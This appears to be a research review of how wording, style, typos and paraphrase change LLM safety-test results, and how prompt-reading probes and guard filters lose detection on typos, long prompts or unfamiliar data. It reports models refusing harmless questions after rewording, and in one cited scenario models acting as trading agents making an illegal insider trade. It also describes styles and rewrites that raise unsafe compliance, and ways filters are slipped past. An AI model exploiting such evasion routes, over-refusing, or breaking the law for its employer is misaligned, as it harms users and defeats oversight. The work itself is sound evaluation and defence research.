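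Both kinds of comparison help explain why model-written test prompts look too tidy. Ivey and colleagues found that a simulator was worse at imitating people whose first message looked less like a model's writing. *TRACER* (2026), which simulates customer-service conversations, lists incomplete utterances and colloquial punctuation among the features common in real messages but often missing from simulated ones. The scoring instructions in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) count it as a fault if a simulated user writes markdown when the real one did not.

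Real prompts have also become less like full sentences. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. Language models labelled the prompts and the two researchers checked the labels. One category is fragments, such as "translate song", and another is raw input, where the user sends only the song lyrics. Over the two years, prompts that leave the requested action unstated gained 14.9 percentage points on prompts that name it.

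Some of that change could come from the sample, because follow-up messages, which can rely on earlier ones, rose from 53.8% of prompts in 2023 to 58.3% in 2025. That 4.5-point rise can explain at most 4.5 of the 14.9 points. The typical AdvBench item, a complete command that opens with "write" or "create", therefore resembles real prompts less than it did in 2023.

Some users specify a format. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,523 requests taken from opening messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers excluded messages that were not in English, concerned code or contained toxic language, then kept the 10% of the rest that a model was most confident contained explicit requirements for the answer. Requirements about format, such as bullet points or a table, had their own category, but the most common requirements concerned what to include, avoid or emphasise. Formatting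 requests are probably rarer in the whole log, because the sample was selected for explicit requirements.

### Separating the format from the harmful request

Safety test prompts often specify a format too, as in "create a list of chemical warfare agents". In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) removed the format from such prompts and retested the models to see whether it affects safety.

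The researchers took harmful requests from seven test sets: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, XSTest, StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct and MedSafetyBench, which covers medical harms. GPT-4o cut each request down to a phrase that stated the harmful aim, using only words from the original. The researchers used the term "style pattern" for the words it removed. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checked the results, and the researchers checked 100 by hand. They dropped the 4% of requests that GPT-4o could not shorten, which left 2,134 pairs of original and shortened requests.

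The style pattern often consists of ordinary words, so the 96% figure is not the share of test items that ask for a format. For example, XSTest's "How can I kill a person?" became "Kill a person", so the pattern was "How can I".

Xiao and colleagues sent both versions to 36 models from seven families, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Unsafe compliance was higher on the original requests for 32 of the 36 models, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral's models had the largest increases, while Llama's and Gemma's had small or negative ones. On SORRY-Bench and on MedSafetyBench, 34 models did worse with the pattern present. Two other safety judges produced similar trends.

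Mistral Nemo, for example, refused the phrase "chemical warfare agents" but complied when asked to create a list of them. These prompts differ in more than layout, because the first names a topic and the second asks for something. Similarly, a chatbot cannot carry out "Kill a person", so it has less opportunity to give an unsafe answer than when someone asks how to do it. Part of the increase probably comes from restoring a proper request.

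The shortening can also bias the comparison the other way. In one of the examples the researchers gave GPT-4o as guidance, a question about plagiarism lost the words "without getting caught". Those words are evidence of bad intent, so removing them could make a model more willing to help.

A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. Xiao and colleagues picked 50 harmful aims from the seven sets and added the same six requests to each, such as "Create a list to" or "Write a news story to". The table shows the average change in unsafe compliance across the 36 models.

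| Requested style | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Code function | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| News story | +13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

The list, the closest of the six styles to a pure change of layout, had the smallest effect. Its average increase of 1.5 points amounts to less than one extra unsafe answer per model, since there were 50 aims. The larger increases came from styles that few people would ask for and that may change the intent as well as the form. A news story about a crime, for example, is different from instructions for committing one. The effects also varied between models, and asking for a legal document raised unsafe compliance in only 16 of the 36.

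The experiment therefore gives little reason to worry that ordinary users who ask for bullet points get many more unsafe answers from these models. The models are from early 2025 or before, but Xiao and colleagues found no relationship between a model's release date or size and how large the effect was in the full comparison.

### Attention to the style pattern

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the affected models focus on the wrong part of the request. A model's attention weights set how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. For every model except GPT-4o mini, the researchers averaged these weights over the style pattern and over the harmful aim, then subtracted the second average from the first.

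Models that gave relatively more attention to the style pattern tended to have larger increases in unsafe compliance, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.46. The relationship did not hold on XSTest or MedSafetyBench. On XSTest, the models gave unsafe answers to only about 3% of requests, which left little variation to explain. On MedSafetyBench, they barely differed in how they divided their attention.

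This evidence is only suggestive. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. They also did not test whether changing a model's attention changed its refusals, so the training data could have caused both the attention and the unsafe answers.

### How training could cause the effect

Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions by training it further on example requests and good answers. Thousands of these requests might ask for a list, and nearly all of those are harmless and get a helpful answer. Xiao and colleagues propose that the model learns to associate requests for a list with helping. When a harmful request also asks for a list, this association works against the model's training to refuse.

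Researchers could check this on the OLMo models because their training data is public. Style patterns that made an OLMo model less safe shared more two-word phrases with its training data than the other patterns did.

For a direct test, Xiao and colleagues changed the training data. They took 1,000 harmless instructions and produced several versions of each: the original, one with the style removed, and ones with a request for a list or a poem at the start or the end. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each styled version, then tested every copy on all versions of the 2,134 harmful requests.

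Fine-tuning made the model less safe in every case, even though all the training examples were harmless. The drop in safety was largest when the harmful requests asked for the same style as the training examples. Mixing in examples without any style made the drop smaller, and it made little difference whether the style request came first or last. Training on lists caused the largest overall drop and also made the model less safe on requests for other styles. Training on the original, varied instructions caused the smallest drop.

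The model had apparently learned to respond to the meaning of the style request, not just to give a helpful answer after certain words, such as "Create a list to". Unsafe compliance still rose significantly when the researchers asked for lists in different words. It rose much less when the harmful requests and the training examples shared only the opening word "Create".

These experiments show that training on one style can produce the effect. Most developers keep their training data private, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference between the 36 models comes from such training.

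### Safety examples in the same style

If training on harmless list requests teaches a model to comply with harmful ones, examples of refused list requests might prevent it. Xiao and colleagues propose SafeStyle, which adds 50 safety examples (harmful requests with refusals) to the fine-tuning data and words the requests in the same style as the rest. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style, with or without safety examples. The table shows how much Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe compliance changed, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the style it was trained on. The middle column is for safety examples in their original, varied wording.

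| Style of training and test | No safety examples | Safety examples, original wording | Safety examples, matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

For lists, safety examples in any style were enough. Matching the style mattered most for poems, legal documents and news stories, where ordinary examples left the model less safe than before. Matching examples also prevented any loss of safety in the other two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families.

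The benefit was smaller on realistic data. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on Dolly and Alpaca, two general collections of instructions in many styles, and worked common phrases from each collection into the 50 safety examples. Unsafe compliance fell in all six cases, but by only 0.6 to 5.8 points more than with ordinary safety examples. Matching the style therefore helps most when a company adapts a model to one narrow kind of writing, such as legal drafting.

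SafeStyle also reduced answer quality only slightly, as measured by how often a judge preferred each model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary instructions in the trained style. Averaged over the six styles, it reduced the gain from fine-tuning by about one percentage point for Qwen and half a point for Llama, and made almost no difference for Gemma. The largest loss was for Qwen in Shakespearean English, where the gain fell from 12.2 points to 6.5. Adding more than 50 safety examples made the models safer but reduced quality further.

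Ordinary instructions are a poor test for over-refusal. A model that has seen 50 refused requests for legal documents might start refusing a harmless request to draft a contract for selling a hunting rifle.

### Scores that mix style with intent

Xiao and colleagues argue that style patterns in test items inflate published rates of unsafe compliance. They recommend that test authors report the rate on the harmful aims alone and the rate after adding common styles from real conversations.

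Reporting both rates would be an improvement, but the rate on bare aims is not the true rate either, because people do ask for lists and use phrases like "how can I". The weighted average introduced earlier gives the right estimate by counting each style in proportion to how often people with harmful requests use it.

A test set's mix of styles can change which model looks safer. In an invented example, model A gives unsafe answers to 2% of plain harmful requests and 12% of those that ask for a list, while model B's rates are 5% and 6%. On a test set where 60% of items ask for a list, the overall unsafe-answer rate is 8.0% for A and 5.6% for B. If only 10% of real harmful requests ask for a list, the rates in actual use are 3.0% for A and 5.1% for B.

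Standard test items can also miss a weakness. After fine-tuning on news stories, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe compliance rose by 34.2 points on harmful requests for news stories but by only 0.8 points on the same requests in their original wording. A developer who ran only the original test sets would have concluded that the fine-tuning was safe. Fine-tuning on legal documents, by contrast, raised the rate on the original wording by 52.3 points, so the original test sets would have revealed the problem.

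### Capitals, final punctuation and spaces

Capitals and spaces can matter because, like typos, they can change the tokens a model receives. Most tokenizers encode "write", "Write" and "WRITE" differently, and many store a word together with the space before it, so an extra space that a reader would hardly notice can change the tokens.

Even changes in spacing have altered refusals in some older open models. It is unclear whether this still holds for models released in 2026. The closest evidence is the audit by Latif and colleagues, but none of its six writing styles isolates spacing, capitals or punctuation.

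A tester could easily settle the question by putting a whole test set into lower case and deleting the final punctuation, which takes a few lines of code. These edits preserve the intent except in rare cases like "Polish" and "polish". Asking for a poem changes a request far more. As with typos, the tester would also need to run the original prompts a second time as a baseline.

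## How much a safety score depends on one wording

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in their original wording and to 15% after someone rewrites them. The new wording may have caused the difference, but the rewrite could also have changed the meaning of some requests, the judge could have scored similar answers differently, or the model could have failed more often by chance.

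### Controls for a rewording experiment

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, addressed each of these problems. They took 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and prepared four other versions of each:

- a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a language such as Japanese or Finnish and back into English
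- a Chinese translation
- a mixed version, which keeps the English sentence but puts its noun phrases into Chinese
- an indirect version, which turns the request into a hypothetical question

Zhou and colleagues prepared the versions in advance and sent identical text to all five models. Some earlier studies had the tested model translate a request before answering it, so a model that translated badly could look safe. Safety-trained models also tend to refuse or soften a harmful request when asked to rewrite it. The researchers therefore used Google Translate and a simple program to produce every version except the indirect questions. DeepSeek-V3, one of the tested models, wrote the indirect questions.

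They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check whether each rewrite kept the harmful intent. It judged that 91.9% of the paraphrases, 93.8% of the translations and 94.1% of the mixed versions did, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions. Some of the indirect questions were so abstract that a safe answer to them is weak evidence of how a model would handle the original request.

Smaller edits also need to be checked for changes in meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that makes one controlled change to a text at a time. A language model compared texts before and after the changes and judged that layout changes always kept the meaning, while word changes, such as typos, dropped words and synonyms, kept it in 74% of comparisons.

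The judge can have a larger effect than the wording of the request. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge model labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on which of 12 versions of its instructions it received. That 24-point range is twice the largest change from any single rewrite in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Using one judge with fixed instructions removes this variation when comparing wordings, but the level of every score still depends on the judge.

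A fixed judge could still be less accurate on Chinese answers than on English ones, which would look like an effect of wording. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had one person label 185 answers without seeing Claude's labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for unsafe compliance was 0.92 on English answers, 0.82 on Chinese answers and 0.81 on answers to mixed-language requests. These values are high, but they rest on a single person's labels.

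An experimenter also has to know how often the result changes when the same prompt is run again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 AdvBench and HarmBench requests five times each on four small open models. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the prompts received different labels in different runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0.

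Some of these changes are mild, because Larsen's labels include partial compliance as well as refusal and compliance. Others came from the judge. One model gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and the judge still labeled those answers inconsistently for nine of the prompts.

Chance has a larger effect on the failure rate when an experimenter counts a request as failed if any of several attempts fails. If a model gave an unsafe answer at random 5% of the time, about 23% of requests would fail at least once in five attempts, even if the wording never changed. An experiment that tries five wordings of each request therefore needs a baseline of five runs of one wording.

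Zhou and colleagues ran this baseline on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. DeepSeek-V3 worded 98% of its repeated answers differently, but the safety label never changed for either model. None of the 370 requests that were safe in the first run became unsafe in a later one (95% confidence interval 0 to 1.0%).

This is good evidence that wording caused the changes in those two models. Larsen's results show that a zero baseline at temperature 0 cannot be assumed for other models, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure the baseline for the remaining three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect.

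### Unsafe answers across five wordings

The table uses the rates that Zhou and colleagues published. The average weights the five wordings equally, and the last column counts a request if the model answered any of its five versions unsafely.

| Model | Canonical wording | Average of five | Lowest and highest single wording | Unsafe in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 7.3% to 13.5% | 16.8% |
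| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 4.3% to 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 10.8% to 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 6.5% to 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 6.8% to 20.0% | 25.1% |

No single wording had the highest unsafe rate for every model. The Chinese translation had the highest rate for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the paraphrase for GPT-4o, and the canonical wording for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The canonical wording also tied for the highest rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

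Comparing the four rewrites with the canonical wording on each of the five models gives 20 comparisons. Six of the differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and in five of those the rewrite made the model's answers safer. The exception was the Chinese translation on GPT-4o-mini, which changed 24 answers from safe to unsafe and only two from unsafe to safe.

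The other 14 comparisons do not rule out an effect from those rewrites. The test uses only the requests whose outcome changed, typically about 26, so about 20 would have to change in one direction and six in the other for the test to detect an effect reliably.

Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the 370 requests got a safe answer in the canonical wording and an unsafe one in at least one other wording. The figures were 9.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the two models with a measured noise baseline. When all five wordings were counted, every model failed on more requests than it did in its worst single wording. The difference ranged from 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 12.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

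Zhou and colleagues checked whether the less faithful rewrites explained this result. When they counted only rewrites that kept the intent, the rate fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. However, the same model judged both the intent and the answers, so misunderstanding a request could affect both judgments.

### How a stable average can hide changes

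Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe answers to 56 requests in each of the canonical, Chinese and mixed wordings. These equal totals don't mean that wording made no difference, because the model failed on 76 different requests across all five wordings.

As with typos, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. When Tran swapped easily confused words in ordinary multiple-choice questions, around fifty of each model's answers changed, but no model's overall accuracy changed much.

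For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average hides even more. Its unsafe answers, by wording, were:

- canonical: 55
- paraphrase: 53
- Chinese translation: 29
- mixed language: 24
- indirect question: 27

These add up to 188 unsafe answers out of 1,850, or 10.2%. They came from 103 of the 370 requests, or 27.8%. Of those 103, 55 got an unsafe answer in the canonical wording and 48 only in another wording. On average, each of the 103 got an unsafe answer in fewer than two of its five wordings.

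The failures still overlap considerably. If failures under each wording had been independent, about 42% of requests would have failed at least once. The model therefore fails on some requests in several wordings, while its results on others depend on the wording.

Zhou and colleagues propose that tests measure dependence on wording by reporting the share of requests that a model refuses in some wordings but not in others. That share was 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 15% and 18% for the two GPT models. It is larger than the share of requests that got a new unsafe answer when reworded, partly because a model can answer a request without saying anything harmful.

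### What one user would get

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to 103 of the 370 requests (27.8%) in at least one of the five wordings. The rate is lower for a person who sends one harmful request once. The model gave unsafe answers to about 38 requests (10%) per wording on average, and to 55 (15%) in the canonical wording.

The failure rate for people who write once is the weighted average from the start of this report, with each wording counted by its share of traffic. If the mix of wordings is the same for every request, this average must fall between the lowest and highest rates for the five wordings, which are 6.5% and 14.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The canonical wording had this model's highest failure rate, so the standard score is at the top of that range.

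The canonical prompt gives an optimistic estimate of a model's safety, as Zhou and colleagues say, if the aim is to measure whether any of several wordings gets an unsafe answer. Compared with the average over their five wordings, however, the canonical score understated safety for three of the five models and overstated it by at most 1.2 points for the other two.

The assumption about the mix fails for someone who keeps rewriting a refused request until a version works. The relevant rate for that person is how often at least one of several wordings works, and testing five prepared rewrites probably understates it. The same rate is relevant when one leaked answer is enough to do the damage, because it does not matter which of many users got it.

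Models can rank differently on the two measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the third safest of the five models by the average, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but the least safe by the share of requests that fail in at least one wording.

The number of requests that fail in at least one wording depends on how many wordings the tester tries, since each extra wording can only add failures. Averaged over the five models, one wording chosen at random found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five wordings. Two wordings found 73%, three found 85% and four found 93%. The fifth added the remaining 7%, so a sixth would probably have found more. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing roughly three wordings, but they warn that their five do not represent all the ways people write.

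### New refusals of harmless requests

Rewording also made models refuse harmless questions. Zhou and colleagues put the 250 safe questions from XSTest through the same rewrites and counted how many each model answered in the canonical wording but refused in at least one other. The rates were 6% for both GPT models, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3.

These rates are similar to those for new unsafe answers, which suggests that rewording makes models less predictable in general. The evidence is weaker than for the harmful requests because the two sets cover different subjects and the noise baseline comes only from the harmful set. The rates are probably lower for ordinary harmless messages, which are less borderline than XSTest questions.

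Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for the same problem in about 10,000 harmless prompts, consisting of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. Two Mistral models refused 4.7% and 4.8% of the prompts. For each refused prompt, the researchers scored how differently the model processed it compared with similar prompts it had answered. By their threshold, 41% of the first model's refusals and 21% of the second's were seriously inconsistent.

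They identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "can't" and "sorry". When Zhou and colleagues tried a keyword detector on their own data, it missed most of the softer refusals. The two Mistral refusal rates may therefore be too low, and the gap between the models' consistency scores could partly reflect differences in how they phrase refusals.

### Limits of the five-wording experiment

The experiment does not show how a model responds to messages people type in a hurry, because none of the rewrites contains typos, slang, missing capitals or pasted text. Three of the four rewrites came from the same translation service, and two of those were partly or wholly in Chinese. Many real users write in Chinese, but English with Chinese noun phrases is probably rare outside bilingual conversation. The fourth rewrite, an indirect question, was made by a different method and on its own added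 1.1 to 4.6 points of new failures in the three models for which the paper gives figures.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025. Zhou and colleagues stopped each answer after 256 tokens, which may have cut off some long answers before they reached anything harmful. They also ran everything at temperature 0, while most deployed chatbots answer with some randomness. They expect randomness to increase the number of requests that fail at least once. Randomness would also raise the noise baseline, so the part of the increase due to wording would be harder to measure.

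### Rewording other kinds of alignment test

A test built on a single scenario depends more on its wording than a set of 370 requests does, because it has no other items to average over. Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* reports an extreme example. In its scenario, a model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company, receives an illegal insider tip and has to decide whether to use it. The researchers wrote 36 versions and ran each 300 times on seven models at temperature 0.7.

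GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. The other four models, from the DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, made it at rates that varied widely between versions of the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest range, 88.7 percentage points. It made the trade in 88.3% of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management and in 43.0% when it was called Meridian Partners. With 300 runs per version, chance would shift each rate by only about six points either way.

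Changing a company's name leaves the dilemma the same, so that comparison isolates the effect of wording. The full rewrites isolate it less well. One example also changed the size of the losses and replaced a "merger" with an "acquisition", and small changes like these could affect how tempting the trade looks.

All four models that broke the law did so more often with the wording published in the original research than on average across the rewrites. Aithos had expected the reverse, since developers might train their models to behave well on a well-known test. The post gives two possible reasons but tests neither. The original wording may contain cues that push models towards the trade, or the models' training data may have included descriptions of the scenario, and the models copied the misbehaviour described there.

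Zhou and colleagues similarly found that the canonical wording was not the safest of the five for any model. AdvBench and HarmBench are among the best-known safety test sets, and a model trained on their exact wording should be safest on the canonical prompts. The result is weak evidence against such training, because translation and indirect phrasing can lower the unsafe rate for other reasons, including weaker intent. But it does show that models do not reliably look safest on the published wording.

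Newer models have been steadier under rewording in at least one kind of test. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible treatments. They rewrote the phrases that carried the ethical conflict, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. The models departed from their usual choice in fewer than 9% of runs, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers reversed the meaning, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, the models changed their choices far more often.

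That last step shows that the test could detect a change. But the models were choosing between two acceptable options, so they may not be as steady when deciding whether to refuse. The researchers also left the rest of each case unchanged.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports a smaller test with a similar result. Three kinds of edit to 64 cases changed GPT-5.5's decision in three, one and two cases respectively, compared with one case between two runs on unchanged text. A sample of 64 cases is too small to distinguish a small effect of wording from chance, or to show that wording has no effect.

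Borderline requests seem to be the most sensitive to wording. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 requests that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, such as diagnosing a security weakness, and tested 20 models on five wordings of each. On average, models answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the requests and all five unsafely for 21%. For the other 25%, some wordings got safe answers and others got unsafe ones.

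Some of that 25% is probably chance. Uppaal and colleagues used the default temperature for the commercial models and report no repeat runs of an unchanged wording. Larsen found that 13% to 24% of prompts got mixed labels over five identical runs at temperature 1.0. Larsen used small models, openly harmful requests and three labels, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they are close enough that the 25% cannot be attributed to wording without a baseline from repeat runs of the same wording.

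*Framing Matters* (2026) measures whether describing a decision from another angle changes a model's choice more often than a plain paraphrase does. One type of reframing changed choices 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing and another 9 points more often, while making the story more vivid had no additional effect. Without the paraphrase baseline, changes caused by any rewording would have looked like effects of the new angle.

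### Reporting the average and the worst case

A safety report could give the average failure rate, weighted by how often each wording occurs in traffic, along with the rate for each wording. The weights for harmful requests are hard to estimate. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both contain many messages flagged by a moderation classifier, but the classifier misses some harmful requests, and both logs are out of date. Until testers have reliable weights, the lowest and highest single-wording rates are still useful because the average for any mix of the tested wordings must lie between them.

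The share of requests that fail in at least one wording is best reported separately from the overall safety score, along with the number of wordings and the number of runs of each. Averaging the two or substituting one for the other would make the result hard to interpret. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a set of audits by Microsoft researchers, found that the rate of acceptable behaviour in conversations about personal crises differed by more than 30 points between the worst kind of test conversation and a natural mixture of kinds.

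Fogliato and colleagues also point out that running more test cases does not turn a test score into an estimate for real traffic. The extra cases only measure the same artificial mix more precisely. A claim about real users needs a separate argument that connects the test cases to what those users send.

The audits suggest also publishing how much a score varies between repeated runs and how much it changes with a different judge. For GPT-5.5 on a deception test, the share of acceptable conversations ranged from 82% to 87% over three reruns of the same scenarios. Changing the judge moved the rate from 80% to 95% on identical conversations. If two models differ by less than these amounts, or by less than the change from one reasonable wording to another, the test does not show which is safer.

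A tester can estimate the weighted average score across wordings with no more prompts than the canonical set contains. For each request, the tester draws one wording at random, with probability equal to that wording's share of traffic, and sends only that one. To find requests that fail in one wording and pass in another, the tester has to send every request in several wordings, and several times in each if the model's answers vary between runs.

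## Filters and probes that read the prompt

Many AI services check prompts with a filter as well as relying on the model to refuse. The filter may be a guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the chat model's internal activations as input. If the filter flags a prompt, the service can block the answer even if the model would have complied.

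A filter can fail on writing that the model handles correctly. In an example from *Latent Undertow*, Llama 3.1 8B was asked "What is the capital of Crance?", read "Crance" as "France" and answered correctly. But the typo changed the numbers a probe would use by more than they usually differ between two unrelated prompts.

### How a probe flags a prompt

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. Developers find the weights by training the probe on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Many probes use only the activation at the last token of the user's message. Language models process text from left to right, so this is the first activation that can reflect the whole message.

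Probes add little computation because the chat model already computes the activations they read. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

Because harmful requests are rare, developers usually set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, then measure the detection rate, the share of harmful prompts that score above the threshold. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 9,990 false alarms, or about ten for every harmful prompt.

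*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set the thresholds of several filters to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Two of the filters flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic, so a threshold set on one log can give a different rate on another.

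### Typos and the probe's threshold

*Latent Undertow* tests the effect of typos by replacing a letter in 100 harmless prompts with its neighbour on the keyboard. In the three models tested, the typo barely changed the activation vector's length but rotated it by 43 to 56 degrees, on average, at the misspelled token. A linear probe's score depends on the vector's direction, so a rotation this large can change the probe's classification.

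About ten tokens after the typo, the disturbance had fallen below 15% of its original size, probably because each later token also draws on many correctly spelled ones. A typo near the start of a long message should therefore have little effect on a probe that reads the last token.

The researchers then trained a last-token probe for Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from 29 public datasets, about a third of them malicious. They tested it on other prompts from the same datasets, both unaltered and with a mix of ordinary slips in spelling, capitals and punctuation. The altered prompts had 3.3 changed characters on average.

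| Measure | Clean prompts | Prompts with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detection at a 5% false-alarm rate | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Ranking accuracy (AUC) | 99.80% | 99.25% |

Ranking accuracy, usually called AUC, is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC fell by only about half a point while the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, so a developer who tracked only AUC would overlook most of the loss in detection. AUC changed little because a malicious prompt can fall below the threshold and still score higher than nearly all harmless prompts. If 12% of malicious prompts dropped to scores that 5% of harmless prompts exceeded, AUC would fall by roughly 0.12 × 5%, or 0.6 points.

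Resetting the threshold does not solve the problem. The 85.4% figure already uses a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the altered prompts. Even at 5% false alarms, the probe detects a smaller share of the altered prompts than of the clean prompts at 1%.

The test is harder on the probe than ordinary typing would be, since most of the slips were close to the token that the probe reads. The researchers do not claim that real users make this combination of mistakes. If 40% of malicious prompts (the upper limit on errors in ShareGPT) contained slips this disruptive, the overall detection rate would be about 92.6%, and the probe would miss nearly three times as many malicious prompts as it does in a test on clean text.

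### Three repairs

One fix is to use activations from several tokens. The researchers compared the last-token probe with four probes that do this, and also tested all five on prompts with typos in about half the words, far more than most people make. The table shows the change in detection rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the probe uses | A few slips near the end | Heavy typos throughout |
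|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Average of the whole message, after a small neural network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Average weighted towards the most relevant tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Using more tokens nearly eliminated the loss from a few typos. A more powerful classifier that still used only the last token lost 12.5 points from them, so its extra capacity did not help. With heavy typos, the plain average over the whole message did worst because it weighted damaged tokens as much as the others.

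Developers can also keep the last-token probe and train it on text with random mistakes. This raised detection on the altered prompts from 85.4% to 93.8% without reducing it on clean ones. However, developers have to guess which mistakes users will make, and some loss of detection remained even for kinds of mistake in the training data.

The third repair relies on the disturbance fading. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, takes the activation at the end of that text, and discards the text before the model answers. A probe trained this way detected 99.3% of clean malicious prompts and 98.7% of altered ones. The extra processing took under 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

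### Prompts from unfamiliar datasets

The probe's 97.4% detection rate on clean prompts depends on being trained on other prompts from the same datasets. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time and trained on the rest, the average AUC fell from 99.8% to between 81% and 92%, depending on the type of probe. The last-token probe detected 96% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench. All five types wrongly flagged more than 97% of one set of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools.

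*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) partly explains this. Some of its datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a probe could get the right answer by recognising a dataset's style. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations 96.6% of the time. Probe accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on unfamiliar data when Fomin used only datasets with both kinds of prompt, so the one-sided datasets are not the whole explanation. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data lost 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data.

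Unfamiliar data reduced detection more than typos did. On the seven held-out datasets with both kinds of prompt, the last-token probe detected 38.9% of clean malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 35.4% of those with typos. Adding the 30-token text raised detection of clean prompts to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points instead of 3.5.

### Probes on long prompts

A short harmful request in a long prompt has little effect on an average over all the tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on cyberattack requests in both short prompts and very long ones filled with code. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 13.7% of the attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the same prompts, missed 8.6% and 6.1% respectively.

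Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens can catch attacks in long prompts, but it can also cause false alarms, because a long prompt has more tokens that might score highly by chance. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average worked better, missing 3.0% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

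### Guard models and long text

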